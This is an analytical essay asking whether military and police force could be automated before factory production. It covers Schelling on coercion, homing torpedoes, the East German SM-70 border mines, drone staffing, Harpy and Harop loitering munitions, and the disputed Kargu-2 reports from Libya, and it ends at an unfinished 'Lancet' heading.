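# Drones, loitering munitions and sentry guns: could force be automated before the factory?

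## The claim that force could be automated before the factory

If AI systems master thinking before robots master handling objects, machines should take over human work in a predictable order. Office work would go first, because people do it on screens. Factory work and other physical production would follow once robots could handle objects well. Soldiering and policing would go last, because a soldier needs most of the abilities a factory worker needs and has to use them outdoors, in unprepared places, against people trying to stop him. This order matters politically because governments have needed many people willing to work, administer and fight for them, and those who fight would be the last they could do without.

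A rival view holds that force could be automated before manufacturing, because destroying things may take less manual skill than making them. Blowing off a car door takes a sensor, an explosive charge and something to carry it, whereas making the door takes skilled hands or a robot that can imitate them. If this difference holds generally, machines could replace soldiers while factories still employ people. The claim depends largely on what counts as force and what counts as automated, though. A drone flown by a pilot in another country is automated only in a limited sense, and a machine that can kill people may not be able to arrest them.

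### Office, factory, force

The office part of the prediction is common in writing about AI. *No Humans Need Apply*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the early losses will come in work that an employer can assign, complete and check entirely on a computer: customer support, bookkeeping, routine legal drafting and much routine programming. According to the essay, employers will be much slower to rely on robots for jobs that involve driving in traffic, working outdoors in all weathers, moving around a cluttered house or nursing the sick. The underlying pattern, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox, is that computers reason more easily than they see and grasp.

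The same argument extends to soldiers. A battlefield combines traffic, weather, clutter and wounded people, and adds an enemy. Anyone who would not yet trust a robot on a hospital ward seems to have even more reason not to trust one in the infantry.

That step is an inference, and no single author sets out the full three-part sequence. Writers on the subject tend to set economic and military automation side by side. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, a review of research on why democracies arise and last, describes an economic path and a military path back to autocracy. He thinks the automation of labour is the larger threat, but does not say which comes sooner. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, lists factories, trucks, white-collar work and wars in a single sentence. The Philippine Star's *A frightening world of tomorrow* (2019), a newspaper column that summarises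 the historian Yuval Noah Harari, describes people losing their economic and military usefulness together. If anything, the historian James (2023) leans the other way, since he finds the change in how people think about collective activity "perhaps clearest in the military".

The order of automation determines who can still refuse to cooperate, and when. Von Knebel's review collects evidence that rulers shared power partly because they needed mass armies and, later, educated workers. Borretti describes how people can use this dependence: workers can halt production, police can stand back while a protest topples a government, and soldiers can mutiny. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that states also depend on citizens for taxes, which could one day come from AI systems instead. If force is automated last, soldiers can still refuse orders after strikes by clerks and welders have lost their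 effect. If force is automated before the factory, welders can still strike, but the government no longer has to find people willing to break the strike.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a future that automating force could lead to, in which a dictator's drones and robots follow orders with total loyalty and put down uprisings. Those machines would have to do much more than hit targets.

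### Why hitting might need less skill than making

Dexterity is the ability to grasp, turn, fit and adjust objects by touch and sight, including objects that vary or bend. A person needs it constantly to thread a floppy bundle of wires through a door panel and feel for the clip on the far side, but hardly needs it to drive a truck into the same panel.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that destroying is easier than building in the preface to his book *Arms and Influence*, in a passage that Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026) reproduces. A house that takes several man-years to build will burn in an hour, and the arsonist needs only a box of matches. Twenty billion dollars of nuclear weapons can destroy more than twenty billion dollars of foreign investment can create. Schelling was writing about cost and effort, not robots. His nuclear example also partly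 counts against the claim that force could be automated before the factory, since somebody has to manufacture the weapons.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, made an engineering argument for this claim in an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They discussed *Slaughterbots*, a short film Russell had initiated, in which tiny computer-generated drones recognise faces and kill people. Russell thought a real version was probably easier to build than the chip for a self-driving car, partly because it could be much less reliable. He said 90 percent reliability would do, and even 50 percent would be fine. He guessed that it would take less than two years with an effort on the scale of a wartime crash project.

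Other estimates at the time varied widely. Russell recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that arms-control campaigners spoke of 20 to 30 years while his robotics colleagues said eighteen months at most. All of these were estimates of when somebody could build such a weapon, which is far easier than replacing an infantry battalion.

Russell compared weapons with self-driving cars, so the comparison with factories needs its own argument. The best one available is that mistakes disrupt an attack less than they disrupt a production line. When a drone misses, its owner loses one drone and can send another, but a robot that misplaces half its welds produces scrap and holds up every station further down the line. An attacker can therefore use a machine that would be too unreliable for a car plant. Misses can also harm bystanders, though,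 so an army that cares about them has to set a higher standard.

An attacker also does not always gain by removing the pilot. Russell told Crowder that someone with a few dozen drones may as well fly them by hand, because human pilots will do it better. The case for autonomy starts when there are tens of thousands of drones and not enough pilots to fly them. Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* extends this argument, suggesting that autonomous drone militaries may one day cost less than infantry at any scale.

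### Destroying, threatening and controlling

Coercion means getting people to do something, or not to do it, by threatening or inflicting harm. This definition follows Schelling. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) describes his 1966 book as arguably the starting point for the study of coercion in modern social science. Some writers use the word more broadly, such as CRInfo (2003), which includes physically constraining people and imprisoning them. The narrower sense is more useful for thinking about machines, because frightening people and physically restraining them require different equipment.

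In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes coercion from brute force. People use brute force to take what they want or keep others out, and it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion depends on what the victim wants and fears, and it succeeds best when nobody has to carry out the threat. The same killing can be either, depending on its purpose. In the American war on the Comanches, Schelling counts hunting them down and exterminating them as brute force, and raiding their villages to make them behave as coercion.

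Brute force itself covers two jobs that differ a great deal for a machine, destroying a person and physically controlling one.

Destruction is the least demanding use of force, because the weapon only has to reach the target and go off. The victim does not have to understand or cooperate.

Threatening someone takes the power to destroy and much else, most of it not mechanical. The victim has to know what the other side wants and believe that obedience will spare him, because, as Schelling points out, certain death gives him no choice to make. This limits the tolerance for error that Russell describes. A weapon that misses half the time can still frighten people into obeying, but one that kills the obedient along with the disobedient gives nobody a reason to obey, although it may well scatter a crowd or empty a village. Threats often fail even when human beings do all the judging and talking.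 According to Small Wars Journal (2025), the historical success rate of compellence, the attempt to make an opponent act rather than merely refrain, is often around 35 percent. That figure is for states and is little guide to how policemen fare with citizens.

Threats also work only against people. Schelling, writing in the 1960s, compares coercion to drivers meeting at a crossroads, each hoping that the other values his car or his limbs enough to give way, and remarks in passing that this will not work against an unmanned vehicle. Two forces of machines can therefore wreck each other, but they can intimidate only the people behind the machines.

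Controlling people is the use of force most like skilled manual work, and it is probably harder than most factory work. Police and soldiers search pockets, take away weapons, put on handcuffs, carry the injured and move prisoners. A struggling person's body varies and bends more than any car part, and officers are usually supposed to avoid injuring it. Small Wars Journal draws a similar distinction between military services, assigning punishment largely to air and naval forces and giving ground armies a special role in brute force.

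An armed machine could avoid much of the need for hands by threatening people into doing the physical work themselves. Schelling writes that by force alone one cannot even lead a horse to water; one has to drag it. A fighter can disable a man with a blow, but to get him to jail it is easier to use a "come-along" hold, which hurts if the man resists and stops hurting while he walks. Similarly, a man at gunpoint will open his own front door, empty his own pockets and climb into the van, and he might do so for a gun on wheels as readily as for a policeman. The method fails with anyone who sits on the ground and refuses, has fainted, or would rather die. A human officer can pick that person up, but an armed machine that cannot lift people can only shoot, wait or leave.

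The claim that force could be automated before the factory is strongest for destroying. For threatening, the claim depends more on judgement and communication than on manual dexterity, and for controlling, it holds only as long as people comply.

### Unmanned, autonomous, unattended

The term "automated" also needs to be broken down, because a machine can remove a person from one place and create work for several people elsewhere. Three tests help to track these changes.

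A weapon is *unmanned* if no person is present where it acts, even if someone steers it from a distance. It is *autonomous* during a given stage of its operation if no person steers it or chooses its target during that stage, so any claim of autonomy must name the stage. A drone that a pilot flies for twenty minutes, and that then follows a marked vehicle by itself for the last few seconds, is autonomous for those seconds. A weapon is *unattended* if nobody has to arm, launch, reload, recharge or repair it. The same definitions apply to factory machines, with "tool" in place of "weapon" and "workpiece" in place of "target".

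| | Unmanned? | Autonomous? | Unattended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes, once in the ground | Yes, at the moment it explodes | Only between laying and explosion; someone has to arm and bury it |
| Remotely piloted drone | Yes | No; a crew steers it and picks the target | No; people fuel, arm, launch and repair it |
| Welding robot | Yes, while it welds behind its fence | Yes, during the weld, along a path that people programmed | No; people maintain it, restock it and often load the parts |

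The landmine does best on these tests, which is a reason to be wary of treating them as a measure of sophistication. It needs no pilot because it goes off when something presses on it, and it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child or accept a surrender. It can destroy and, with a warning sign beside it, threaten. That threat can keep people out of a field but cannot make them do anything more complicated.

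The drone is a far more capable weapon, but it passes only one of the three tests. Its crew has moved from the cockpit to a control station, and it still needs mechanics. The pilot is much safer, but a government that wants to depend on fewer people may gain very little until one pilot can handle many aircraft or none of them needs a pilot.

A welding robot performs well because engineers have arranged the plant so that each car body arrives in the same position, which lets it repeat the same movement all day. Armies can rarely make an enemy's movements that predictable, although a fixed gun covering a strip of cleared ground works in conditions closer to the factory's than most weapons do.

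The last test depends on dexterity. A machine can fly to a target and explode, or turn a gun and fire it, with almost no ability to handle objects. But changing a battery, fitting a charge, clearing a jammed gun and replacing a bent propeller are all fiddly handling tasks, often involving dirty or damaged parts. They closely resemble the factory jobs that robots have been slow to take over. A force could pass the first two tests completely and still need a large human workforce a few kilometres behind it, as well as the factory workers who build its weapons.

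## Hitting and making before 1990

By the eighteenth century people had automated the shooting of trespassers. A spring gun was an ordinary firearm, often a shotgun, that fired when somebody walked into a string. Landowners set spring guns against poachers, householders set them against burglars, and people put them in graveyards to stop thieves from digging up fresh corpses to sell to anatomists. The gun saved a night watchman's wages, but somebody had to set and reload it, and everyone with legitimate business on the property had to know where it was.

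In 1827 Parliament banned spring guns (guns fired by a tripped string) and mantraps (steel-jawed snares that caught trespassers by the leg) in England. It made an exception for houses between sunset and sunrise, as a defence against burglars. The exception makes technical sense because a string can't distinguish between people, so it picks out the right ones only where almost nobody else goes. Nearly anyone who trips a string in a locked house at night is a burglar, but in a wood it may be a child or the gamekeeper.

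Landmines have the same weakness, and like the spring gun, they can only wait for a victim to come to them. During the Second World War, engineers built weapons that could go after a target by themselves.

### Weapons that steer themselves

German submarines first carried torpedoes that steered by sound in March 1943. An improved model followed in August, and from September crews used it widely against merchant convoys and their escorts. The United States built a similar weapon for aircraft to drop on submarines. The Navy called it the Mark 24 mine to hide that it was a homing torpedo. It circled for up to ten minutes, searching for a target by sound. Factories built about 4,000.

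Homing is simple because the machine has to keep only one number small, the angle between its heading and the direction of the sound. If the sound comes from the left, the torpedo turns left, measures again and corrects again. If each correction halves the remaining error, a torpedo that starts 40 degrees off is 20 degrees off after one correction, 10 after two, and about 0.04 after ten. A bad measurement early on does little harm, because later ones make up for it and the signal usually gets stronger as the torpedo gets closer. A real target moves, so the torpedo has to keep correcting, but the task stays the same.

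The torpedo's task ends when it hits the target, so it does not have to slow down, grip anything, let go or come back. A robot arm can use the same kind of correction to bring its fingers to a bolt, but the hard part begins when it touches the bolt.

These weapons also needed very little perception. The torpedo turned towards a loud noise in the water and carried no description of a ship. The heat-seeking missile, which the US Navy brought into service in 1956 as the Sidewinder, turned towards a hot engine against a cold sky. This made them easy to fool. Ships towed noisemakers to draw torpedoes away, pilots learned to drop flares, and early heat-seekers sometimes steered towards the sun. A man lying in a wood gives off no signal that a 1950s missile could have distinguished from his surroundings.

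Homing did not replace many people either, because it automated only part of the aiming. An aircrew still had to find the submarine, decide to attack it and carry the torpedo to the right area, so the weapon was autonomous only during its search and final approach.

The American Phalanx, an automatic ship-defence gun that entered service in 1980, uses radar to find and track incoming missiles. It can fire without a person choosing each target, because a missile can arrive before the crew has time to decide. Sailors switch the gun on and keep it loaded. It needs little supervision because few harmless things fly low and fast straight at a warship. Armies only later installed guns that detect people on land, where a gun is much more likely to detect something harmless.

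### The SM-70 on the East German border

East Germany is the fullest early case of a government using self-firing weapons against its own citizens. About two and a half million people fled to West Germany between 1949 and 1961, according to a 2001 European Court of Human Rights judgment reproduced by the MELA Project (2019). The East German government built the Berlin Wall in August 1961 to stop the flow, and also fortified the much longer border between the two German states.

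Buried mines came first. Soldiers laid more than a million of them along some 800 kilometres between 1961 and 1983, according to *Verwundet geborgen* (Schmole, 2015), a study of people wounded while trying to escape. Deer set them off, and rain and floods carried some of them hundreds of metres into fields and streams on both sides.

Planners wanted to replace them with the SM-70, a mine fixed to the border fence that sprayed steel fragments when somebody disturbed a tripwire. According to the Stasi Mediathek, an online archive of the East German secret police's files, troops mounted it so that it fired over East German ground. They began installing it in late 1970 or in 1971, depending on the account, and eventually put up about 60,000 along 440 kilometres of fence, roughly a third of the border. They chose rural stretches where many people tried to escape and never used the device at the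 Berlin Wall. Installation cost 100,000 East German marks per kilometre, or about 44 million in all.

Erich Lutter, a weapons official in the SS, had already drawn up a scheme in 1942 for automatic firing devices on the fences of concentration camps and ghettos, so that a few guards could hold many prisoners. Nobody built the devices. The journalist Georg Bensch claims that Lutter's plans reached East Germany by way of the Soviet Union, but the claim seems to rest on his account alone.

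Anything that touched the SM-70's wire could set it off. Birds did so by perching, so the troops strung a harmless second wire above the first for the birds to sit on. This helped only somewhat, because deer, wind, ice, falling branches, brambles and stone-throwing West Germans still set it off. Every explosion destroyed the mine, so somebody had to go out and fit a new one.

The SM-70 was closer to a large spring gun than to a weapon that could find and shoot people by itself. But East German officials publicly called it an "automatic firing device", and many people in the West, including intelligence officers, imagined the more capable weapon. The rumour probably frightened people more than an accurate description would have.

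Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner living in Hamburg, ended the mystery in March 1976, when he crept up to the fence, took down a live SM-70 and handed it to the West German authorities. He stole a second one in April. The SM-70 was supposed to reduce the need for guards, but the border troops then assigned 29 men to lie in wait for him and prevent another theft. They shot him dead at the fence on 1 May.

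The rest of the border needed people as well. By 1989 it had nearly 700 watchtowers and about a thousand observation bunkers. Guards walked the strip of earth beside the fence several times a day looking for footprints, and engineers harrowed it and sprayed it with weedkiller to keep it bare. A command post registered each SM-70 explosion, but men had to go and see what had caused it. According to the Stasi Mediathek, a single chemical works near Dessau made the mines, and the secret police kept it under surveillance.

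More than three years after the first SM-70s went up, the leadership was still asking its soldiers to shoot. According to minutes of the National Defence Council for 3 May 1974, excerpted in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Einwandfreies Schussfeld gewährleisten*, the party leader Erich Honecker wanted guards to use their firearms ruthlessly against anyone breaking through, and superiors to commend those who had done so successfully. Schmole adds that a soldier who stopped an escape could expect a medal and a cash bonus. The government needed such rewards because a guard could choose to miss, as Willy Brandt, then mayor of West Berlin, had publicly urged the guards to do in 1962. Appeals like his could not affect the SM-70, which was set off by a tripwire, and this is probably the clearest political advantage it gave the government.

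Even when a self-firing device worked as intended, it automated only the wounding. Soldiers and doctors still had to carry, treat and imprison the person left bleeding beside the fence. Holger Weck testified that after the devices had nearly killed him, he lay there for an hour and a half before anyone took him to hospital. A doctor who treated another wounded escaper told a court in 1995 that she had never seen anything like the splinters in the head, lung, liver and knees. Schmole reports both testimonies.

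No reliable toll exists for the SM-70 alone. In *Bei Fluchtversuchen starben in der Ostsee und an den Grenzen von Ostblockstaaten* (2023), the Forschungskonsortium "Eiserner Vorhang", a team from three German universities, counts 133 people who died trying to escape across the inner German border, but it sorts them by place, not weapon. Mine accidents also killed five East German border soldiers. Schmole reports that experts usually put the number of wounded at about 1,000. She estimates at least 6,000 across all East Germany's borders between 1949 and 1989, but this figure is very rough because she multiplies deaths by a ratio of wounded to dead taken from a few short periods. She also reports that no weapon injured more escapers than the Kalashnikov, which a guard had to fire.

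Honecker announced on 5 October 1983 that East Germany would remove the SM-70s. Chronik der Mauer, a German history site about the Wall, dates the removal of the last ones to the end of 1984 and of the buried mines to July 1985. It gives a legal reason. A United Nations convention was about to come into force for East Germany, and one of its protocols forbade the use of mines and booby traps against civilians. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the government had chosen to join the convention. East Germany was short of hard currency, and West Germany had made removal of the SM-70s a condition of closer trade relations. Honecker also considered the devices expensive, troublesome and bad for the country's image. He hoped to replace them with an electronic alarm system, but the state could not afford it.

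The border stayed closed for more than four years after the last mine was removed, so fences, alarms and armed men were evidently enough to hold it. The SM-70 had made crossing more dangerous without making the guards unnecessary.

### Robots that weld and paint

General Motors put the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to work in 1961 at a plant in Ewing Township, New Jersey. The plant had built torpedo bombers during the Second World War and now made door handles and body mouldings. The robot's inventor, George Devol, had applied for a patent in 1954 under the title "Programmed Article Transfer". The arm repeated a stored series of movements that moved hot metal castings from one place to another. It did not need to see the castings because each one arrived in the same position.

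Welding and painting soon followed, for similar reasons. In spot welding, a clamp holds the sheets of a car body in place while the robot moves a heavy welding gun to one programmed point after another and squeezes. The robot can be a millimetre or two out and still make a sound weld. A painting robot does not touch the car, and its spray covers a band wide enough to hide small errors. Both jobs also exposed workers to fumes and heavy lifting, so managers had a good reason to pay for a machine.

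Welding and painting are more like aiming than handling. A welding robot moves to a spot and closes its gun, and a painting robot points and sprays. Neither has to pick up a loose part, turn it and fit it into a gap. The first factory jobs to go to robots were therefore largely those that, like firing a weapon, required a machine to get to the right place and then trigger something.

People continued to do final assembly, though engineers wanted to automate it. In the 1970s the robotics pioneer Victor Scheinman developed an arm called PUMA, short for Programmable Universal Machine for Assembly, at Devol's company, Unimation, with General Motors' backing. Arms of this kind could put small rigid parts together when other equipment presented each part in a known position. Those conditions don't hold inside a car, where wires sag, rubber seals stretch, and a trim panel can need a push in one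 corner and a twist in another. A robot that only repeats stored movements keeps pushing when a part catches, whereas a worker feels the catch, backs off and tries a slightly different angle without thinking about it.

### Moravec's explanation

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This is the best-known statement of the general pattern, which Marvin Minsky, Rodney Brooks and others also described in the 1980s.

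The usual explanation is that our ancestors had many millions of years to evolve the ability to see, balance and move, while abstract reasoning is recent. On this account, the long evolution of the older skills is why we find them easy and also why we cannot say how we do them. In Minsky's words, "we're least aware of what our minds do best". A programmer can write down the rules of checkers but not the rules for finding a sleeve with one's arm. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, and it accounts better for why engineers underestimated the problem than for how long the problem would last.

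Moravec's observation is not obviously a reason to expect force to be automated before the factory. He named perception and mobility as hard for machines, and a soldier in a forest needs both at least as much as a fitter on an assembly line does. If machines see badly, they should be bad at finding enemies as well as cables. Early homing weapons avoided this problem because ships and jets give off strong signals against plain backgrounds, and the SM-70 avoided it because a tripwire on a closed border does not need vision. Weapons have an advantage over assembly robots mostly in what they must do after finding the object.

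### A cable connector and a parked vehicle

To isolate that difference, suppose two machines have been given the positions of the objects they act on. One has to plug a cable connector into its socket behind a car's dashboard, and the other has to strike a parked vehicle. The numbers below are illustrative.

The connector has to enter its socket to within perhaps half a millimetre, the right way round and at nearly the right angle. The vehicle is nearly two metres wide, so a machine aiming at the middle can be off by almost a metre and still hit. In position alone, the allowable error is more than a thousand times larger for hitting the vehicle than for inserting the connector.

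Force matters just as much, because too light a push leaves the connector half in and too hard a push at a slight angle bends a pin. The robot therefore has to measure the resistance and adjust its push within a fraction of a second, as a person does with a fingertip. In the collision, no force is too great, and the machine doesn't need to stay intact.

The robot's task also varies from car to car. Two cars of the same model have identical connectors, but the cable behind each connector is bent, twisted or tucked away a little differently, and it moves when the robot touches it. Parked vehicles differ in size, colour and shape, but these differences hardly affect the collision. They matter for recognising the vehicle, which the example has set aside and which was well beyond the weapons of the time.

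The biggest difference between striking a target and fitting a connector is the number of steps. The striking machine travels, corrects its course and arrives. The robot needs eight steps to fit one connector: it has to find the loose end, grip it without trapping a wire, turn it, move the other cables aside, bring it to the socket, feel for the edge, push until it clicks and tug to check. A worker at a single station may do several such jobs before the car moves on.

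Small failure rates compound over a long sequence of steps. A robot that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time has about a 61 percent chance of completing 50 steps in a row (0.99^50). To finish 99 percent of the time, it could fail at only about one step in 5,000. A machine with only four steps could fail at each of them about one time in six and still succeed in half its attempts, which, as Russell argued, may be good enough for a weapon.

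The calculation treats every failure as final, but a person on an assembly line can usually correct one. If the robot notices each failed step and can try once more with the same odds, it succeeds at each step 99.99 percent of the time and finishes all 50 in about 99.5 percent of attempts. Much of a fitter's skill lies in recovering from mistakes like this. Recovery is difficult for a machine because it first has to notice the mistake, and because trying again cannot undo some mistakes, such as a bent pin.

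Repeated attempts help less than a weapon's 50 percent hit rate suggests. If misses were independent, at least one of three attempts would hit nearly 88 percent of the time. But misses often share a cause, and the fog or decoy that defeats the first weapon may well defeat the next two. An enemy also looks for such weaknesses, a problem that machines handling car parts don't face.

Bystanders aside, failure is also easier to tolerate in a weapon than on an assembly line. A miss may warn the enemy, but a badly seated connector can go unnoticed behind a finished dashboard and cut out months later on a motorway, and the manufacturer may then have to recall thousands of cars.

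Automated weapons also contain cables that someone has to plug in during assembly. Workers in ordinary wartime factories fitted together the 4,000 American homing torpedoes by hand.

### Factories still replaced more people

Factories automated much of their fixed, repetitive work decades before armies automated anything comparable, which is the best early counterexample to the idea that force could be automated first. By the 1980s, rows of robots were welding car bodies with hardly anyone beside them. Armies had homing missiles and automatic ship guns by then, but they still consisted of large numbers of people, as did the East German border troops. Judged by jobs lost, production was being automated first.

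The order looks different if we judge by when machines could first do the task. Torpedoes were homing on ships by sound eighteen years before the Unimate factory robot lifted its first casting. But the torpedo took over only a few minutes of a sailor's work, much less than the whole shift that a welding robot took over from a welder.

Factories had a stronger economic reason to automate than armies did. A welding robot earns back part of its price every working day, whereas most weapons stay in storage, and a government with conscription can get soldiers cheaply. Factory owners also control their surroundings, which armies usually can't. East Germany came close to that control on its border, where it cleared, raked and fenced the ground and forbade people to enter. The SM-70 automated force there by the factory's method of controlling the surroundings, but deer still got in.

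The early record therefore does not support a general rule that hitting comes before making. Where people could set up the surroundings in advance, making often came first and replaced far more workers. The claim holds up better elsewhere. At sea and in the air, where targets moved freely and tried to escape, machines were hitting them by the 1940s and 1950s, while in 1990 carmakers still relied on people to plug in cables, even inside their own plants.

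## Armed drones and loitering munitions since the 1990s

The homing torpedoes and missiles of the mid-twentieth century still needed a crew to carry them close to the enemy. The Predator, an American propeller aircraft flown by radio and satellite link, moved that crew to the ground. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), the Pentagon first used it in 1995, to gather intelligence in the Balkans. Its operators could watch a target for hours, but it carried no weapons, so they had to ask somebody else to attack. In February 2001 the Air Force test-fired a Hellfire, a laser-guided anti-tank missile, from a Predator, and by October armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan. The Washington Times (2020) reports that the larger Reaper made its first strike there in October 2007, against insurgents who were attacking American troops.

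### The people behind one patrol

The US Air Force counts its drone operations in combat air patrols. A patrol keeps one aircraft over an area day and night, with another replacing it when it runs low on fuel. Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission*, an Air Force article about remotely piloted aircraft, follows a single flight. A launch crew at an airfield near the war starts the aircraft and takes off by direct radio. Creech Air Force Base's *SLR* explains that the satellite link's delay is too long for pilots to take off or land by hand from the United States. Once the aircraft has climbed, the launch crew hands it over by satellite to a second crew in the United States. The launch crew takes it back at the end of the flight and lands it.

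In the second crew, the pilot flies, the sensor operator points the cameras, and an intelligence coordinator passes on information about terrain, weather and threats. Analysts at another site watch the live video. A regional headquarters decides where the aircraft goes, and a controller with the troops on the ground can radio for a strike. All of them work in shifts. Mechanics, weather forecasters, schedulers and others from more than 30 Air Force career fields support them, according to a second article, Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together*.

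The analysts can't always tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun, though Clausen writes that they can. In August 2021 a Reaper crew killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after the military had watched the driver of the targeted car for about eight hours. Recognising the target remained the hardest part of the job even with many trained people working on it.

In 2009, General Norton Schwartz, then head of the Air Force, presented a chart showing 189 support staff for one Predator or Reaper patrol. "They're very manpower-intensive," he said, according to AIN (2010), an aviation news service. The Los Angeles Times (2011) gives a later Air Force figure of 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours, compared with fewer than 100 per mission for an F-16 fighter.

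Few of the people needed for a drone patrol fly the aircraft. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) lists the staff by role, and its figures add up to about 210 people. Of these, 14 are pilots, 14 are sensor operators, 77 do maintenance, and 42 work on video and intercepted signals.

Comparing the staff of a drone patrol with that of an F-16 is partly misleading, because a patrol runs around the clock, whereas a fighter mission usually lasts a few hours. Norton (2016), in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, a study for the Pentagon, gives ten pilots and ten sensor operators per patrol. Filling one pilot's seat for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting leave, training or paperwork. By the same arithmetic, a staff of 168 working 40-hour weeks has only about 40 people on duty at a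 time. Keeping an F-16 over the same spot all week would take several fighters and pilots, as well as refuelling aircraft, and probably far more people than the drone.

The other reason drones need so many staff is that somebody has to watch the video. A fighter pilot may look at a village for a few minutes, but a drone films it all day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the staff for one patrol by the Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, at about 260, of whom some 160 are imagery analysts. Drones can stay up much longer than crewed aircraft because they have no pilot on board to get tired, and longer flights require more analysts.

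Software has since taken over some of the flying. The Reaper's autopilot can now handle takeoff and landing over the satellite link, which greatly reduces the staff and equipment needed near the runway. A human crew still has to supervise, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

The Reaper reduced the cost of training pilots. Norton puts initial training for a drone pilot at about 70,000 dollars, a twentieth of the cost for a fighter pilot. But from at least 2016, the Air Force had fewer drone pilots and sensor operators than it had authorised, according to a congressional audit summarised by The Washington Times. It also came to depend on civilian contractors. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 2011 that American drone operations would stop without them.

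### Harpy and Harop

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that waits over an area, then dives on a target, destroying itself. Israel Aerospace Industries developed an early one, the Harpy, in the 1980s to attack the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints an article by the journalist James Vincent that describes the Harpy. Troops launch it from the ground towards an area, where it can circle for up to nine hours. It detects air-defence radars by their radio signals and dives on any it finds. No person picks the radar, so the Harpy searches, selects and attacks autonomously.

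The Harpy homes on a signal much as the wartime American torpedo did. Radar crews who fear an attack switch off their sets, and a missile already on its way may then lose its target. The Harpy's main advance was that it could wait for hours until the crew switched the radar on again.

A Harpy can also identify an air-defence radar by its transmissions. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare whom Vincent interviewed, points out that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. But airports and ships do have radars, so the people launching a Harpy still have to choose the area carefully.

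The Harpy can be used to threaten a radar crew without communicating with it. If the crew keeps its radar off, the weapon has nothing to attack, but the crew also cannot use the radar to aim missiles at aircraft. Compliance means switching off the radar, so the weapon automatically spares crews that comply. Very few other forms of compliance are as easy for a machine to detect.

The same company's later Harop sends video to an operator, who can look for a target, start the dive and call it off. This lets it attack things that give off no radar signal, such as a parked truck or a gun under a tree, but it depends on the operator and on a radio link that the enemy can jam. The Harop was less autonomous in this role than the older weapon because its designers had added targets that only a person could reliably recognise.

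### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

Azerbaijan used Harops in autumn 2020 in its 44-day war with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region that Armenians had controlled since the 1990s. It also flew the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish armed drone that works much like a small Predator. Azerbaijan sent old An-2 biplanes without pilots over the front to find the air defences. Armenian crews who fired at them revealed their positions, which drones could then attack.

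The Azerbaijani government published film of the strikes almost daily, and many commentators called the war a victory for drones. The films probably exaggerated the drones' share of the damage, because drones record their own hits and artillery shells do not. But the drones clearly did great harm to Armenian tanks, guns and air defences. Operators of the two main types, the TB2 and the Harop, normally chose targets on a screen.

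Capturing ground still took infantry, because drones couldn't search a house or guard a prisoner. The decisive battle was for Shusha, a hilltop town above the road to the region's capital. Azerbaijani soldiers reached it on foot through wooded ravines, carrying light weapons, and fought for it street by street. Azerbaijan's drones had destroyed much of the equipment that could have stopped them. Azerbaijan lost about 2,900 soldiers in the war despite controlling most of the sky.

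### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives on its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision, and STM advertises software that works against vehicles and people. The drone became famous in 2021 as the first robot to hunt down people by itself, though it may never have done so.

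The story came from a report that a UN panel of experts on Libya published in March 2021. A year earlier, the Tripoli government's forces had driven back those of General Khalifa Haftar. In the passage Rešlová reproduces, the panel writes that convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. It adds that the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

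The panel does not state that a Kargu-2 selected a person by itself or killed anyone. The "or" means that ordinary armed drones may have done the hunting, and "remotely engaged" fits a weapon with an operator at least as well as one without. The sentence about programming describes how the weapons could work, but as Vincent notes, it leaves unclear whether any attack took place without a connection to an operator.

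The press picked up the UN report in late May. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened with an attack on soldiers by a drone that could choose its own targets, then added "if confirmed" and acknowledged that nobody knew whether the drone had killed anyone. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* went further and suggested that the drone had acted without anybody consulting a human. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) was more careful and pointed out that the report mentioned no casualties from the drone. Most of these articles contained a "may", but readers could easily conclude that the UN had documented a killing by an autonomous machine.

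Even Vincent, who wrote to correct the record, seems to have misread one line of the report. He says it describes Haftar's forces as having "suffered significant casualties" from the drones and autonomous weapons, but the phrase follows a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir anti-aircraft missile systems and appears to refer to those systems.

The experts Vincent consulted disagreed. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that machine learning had picked targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could work that way but that outsiders didn't necessarily know whether it had. He also noted that long-range missiles and howitzers had been used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Kallenborn concedes that a Kargu-2 flying itself looks exactly like one under manual control. Investigators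 would probably need the drone's software records or testimony from its crew to settle the matter. The Libyan episode is good evidence that by 2020 an army had a weapon whose maker advertised that it could pick targets with machine learning, but it is weak evidence that anyone used that ability.

### Lancet

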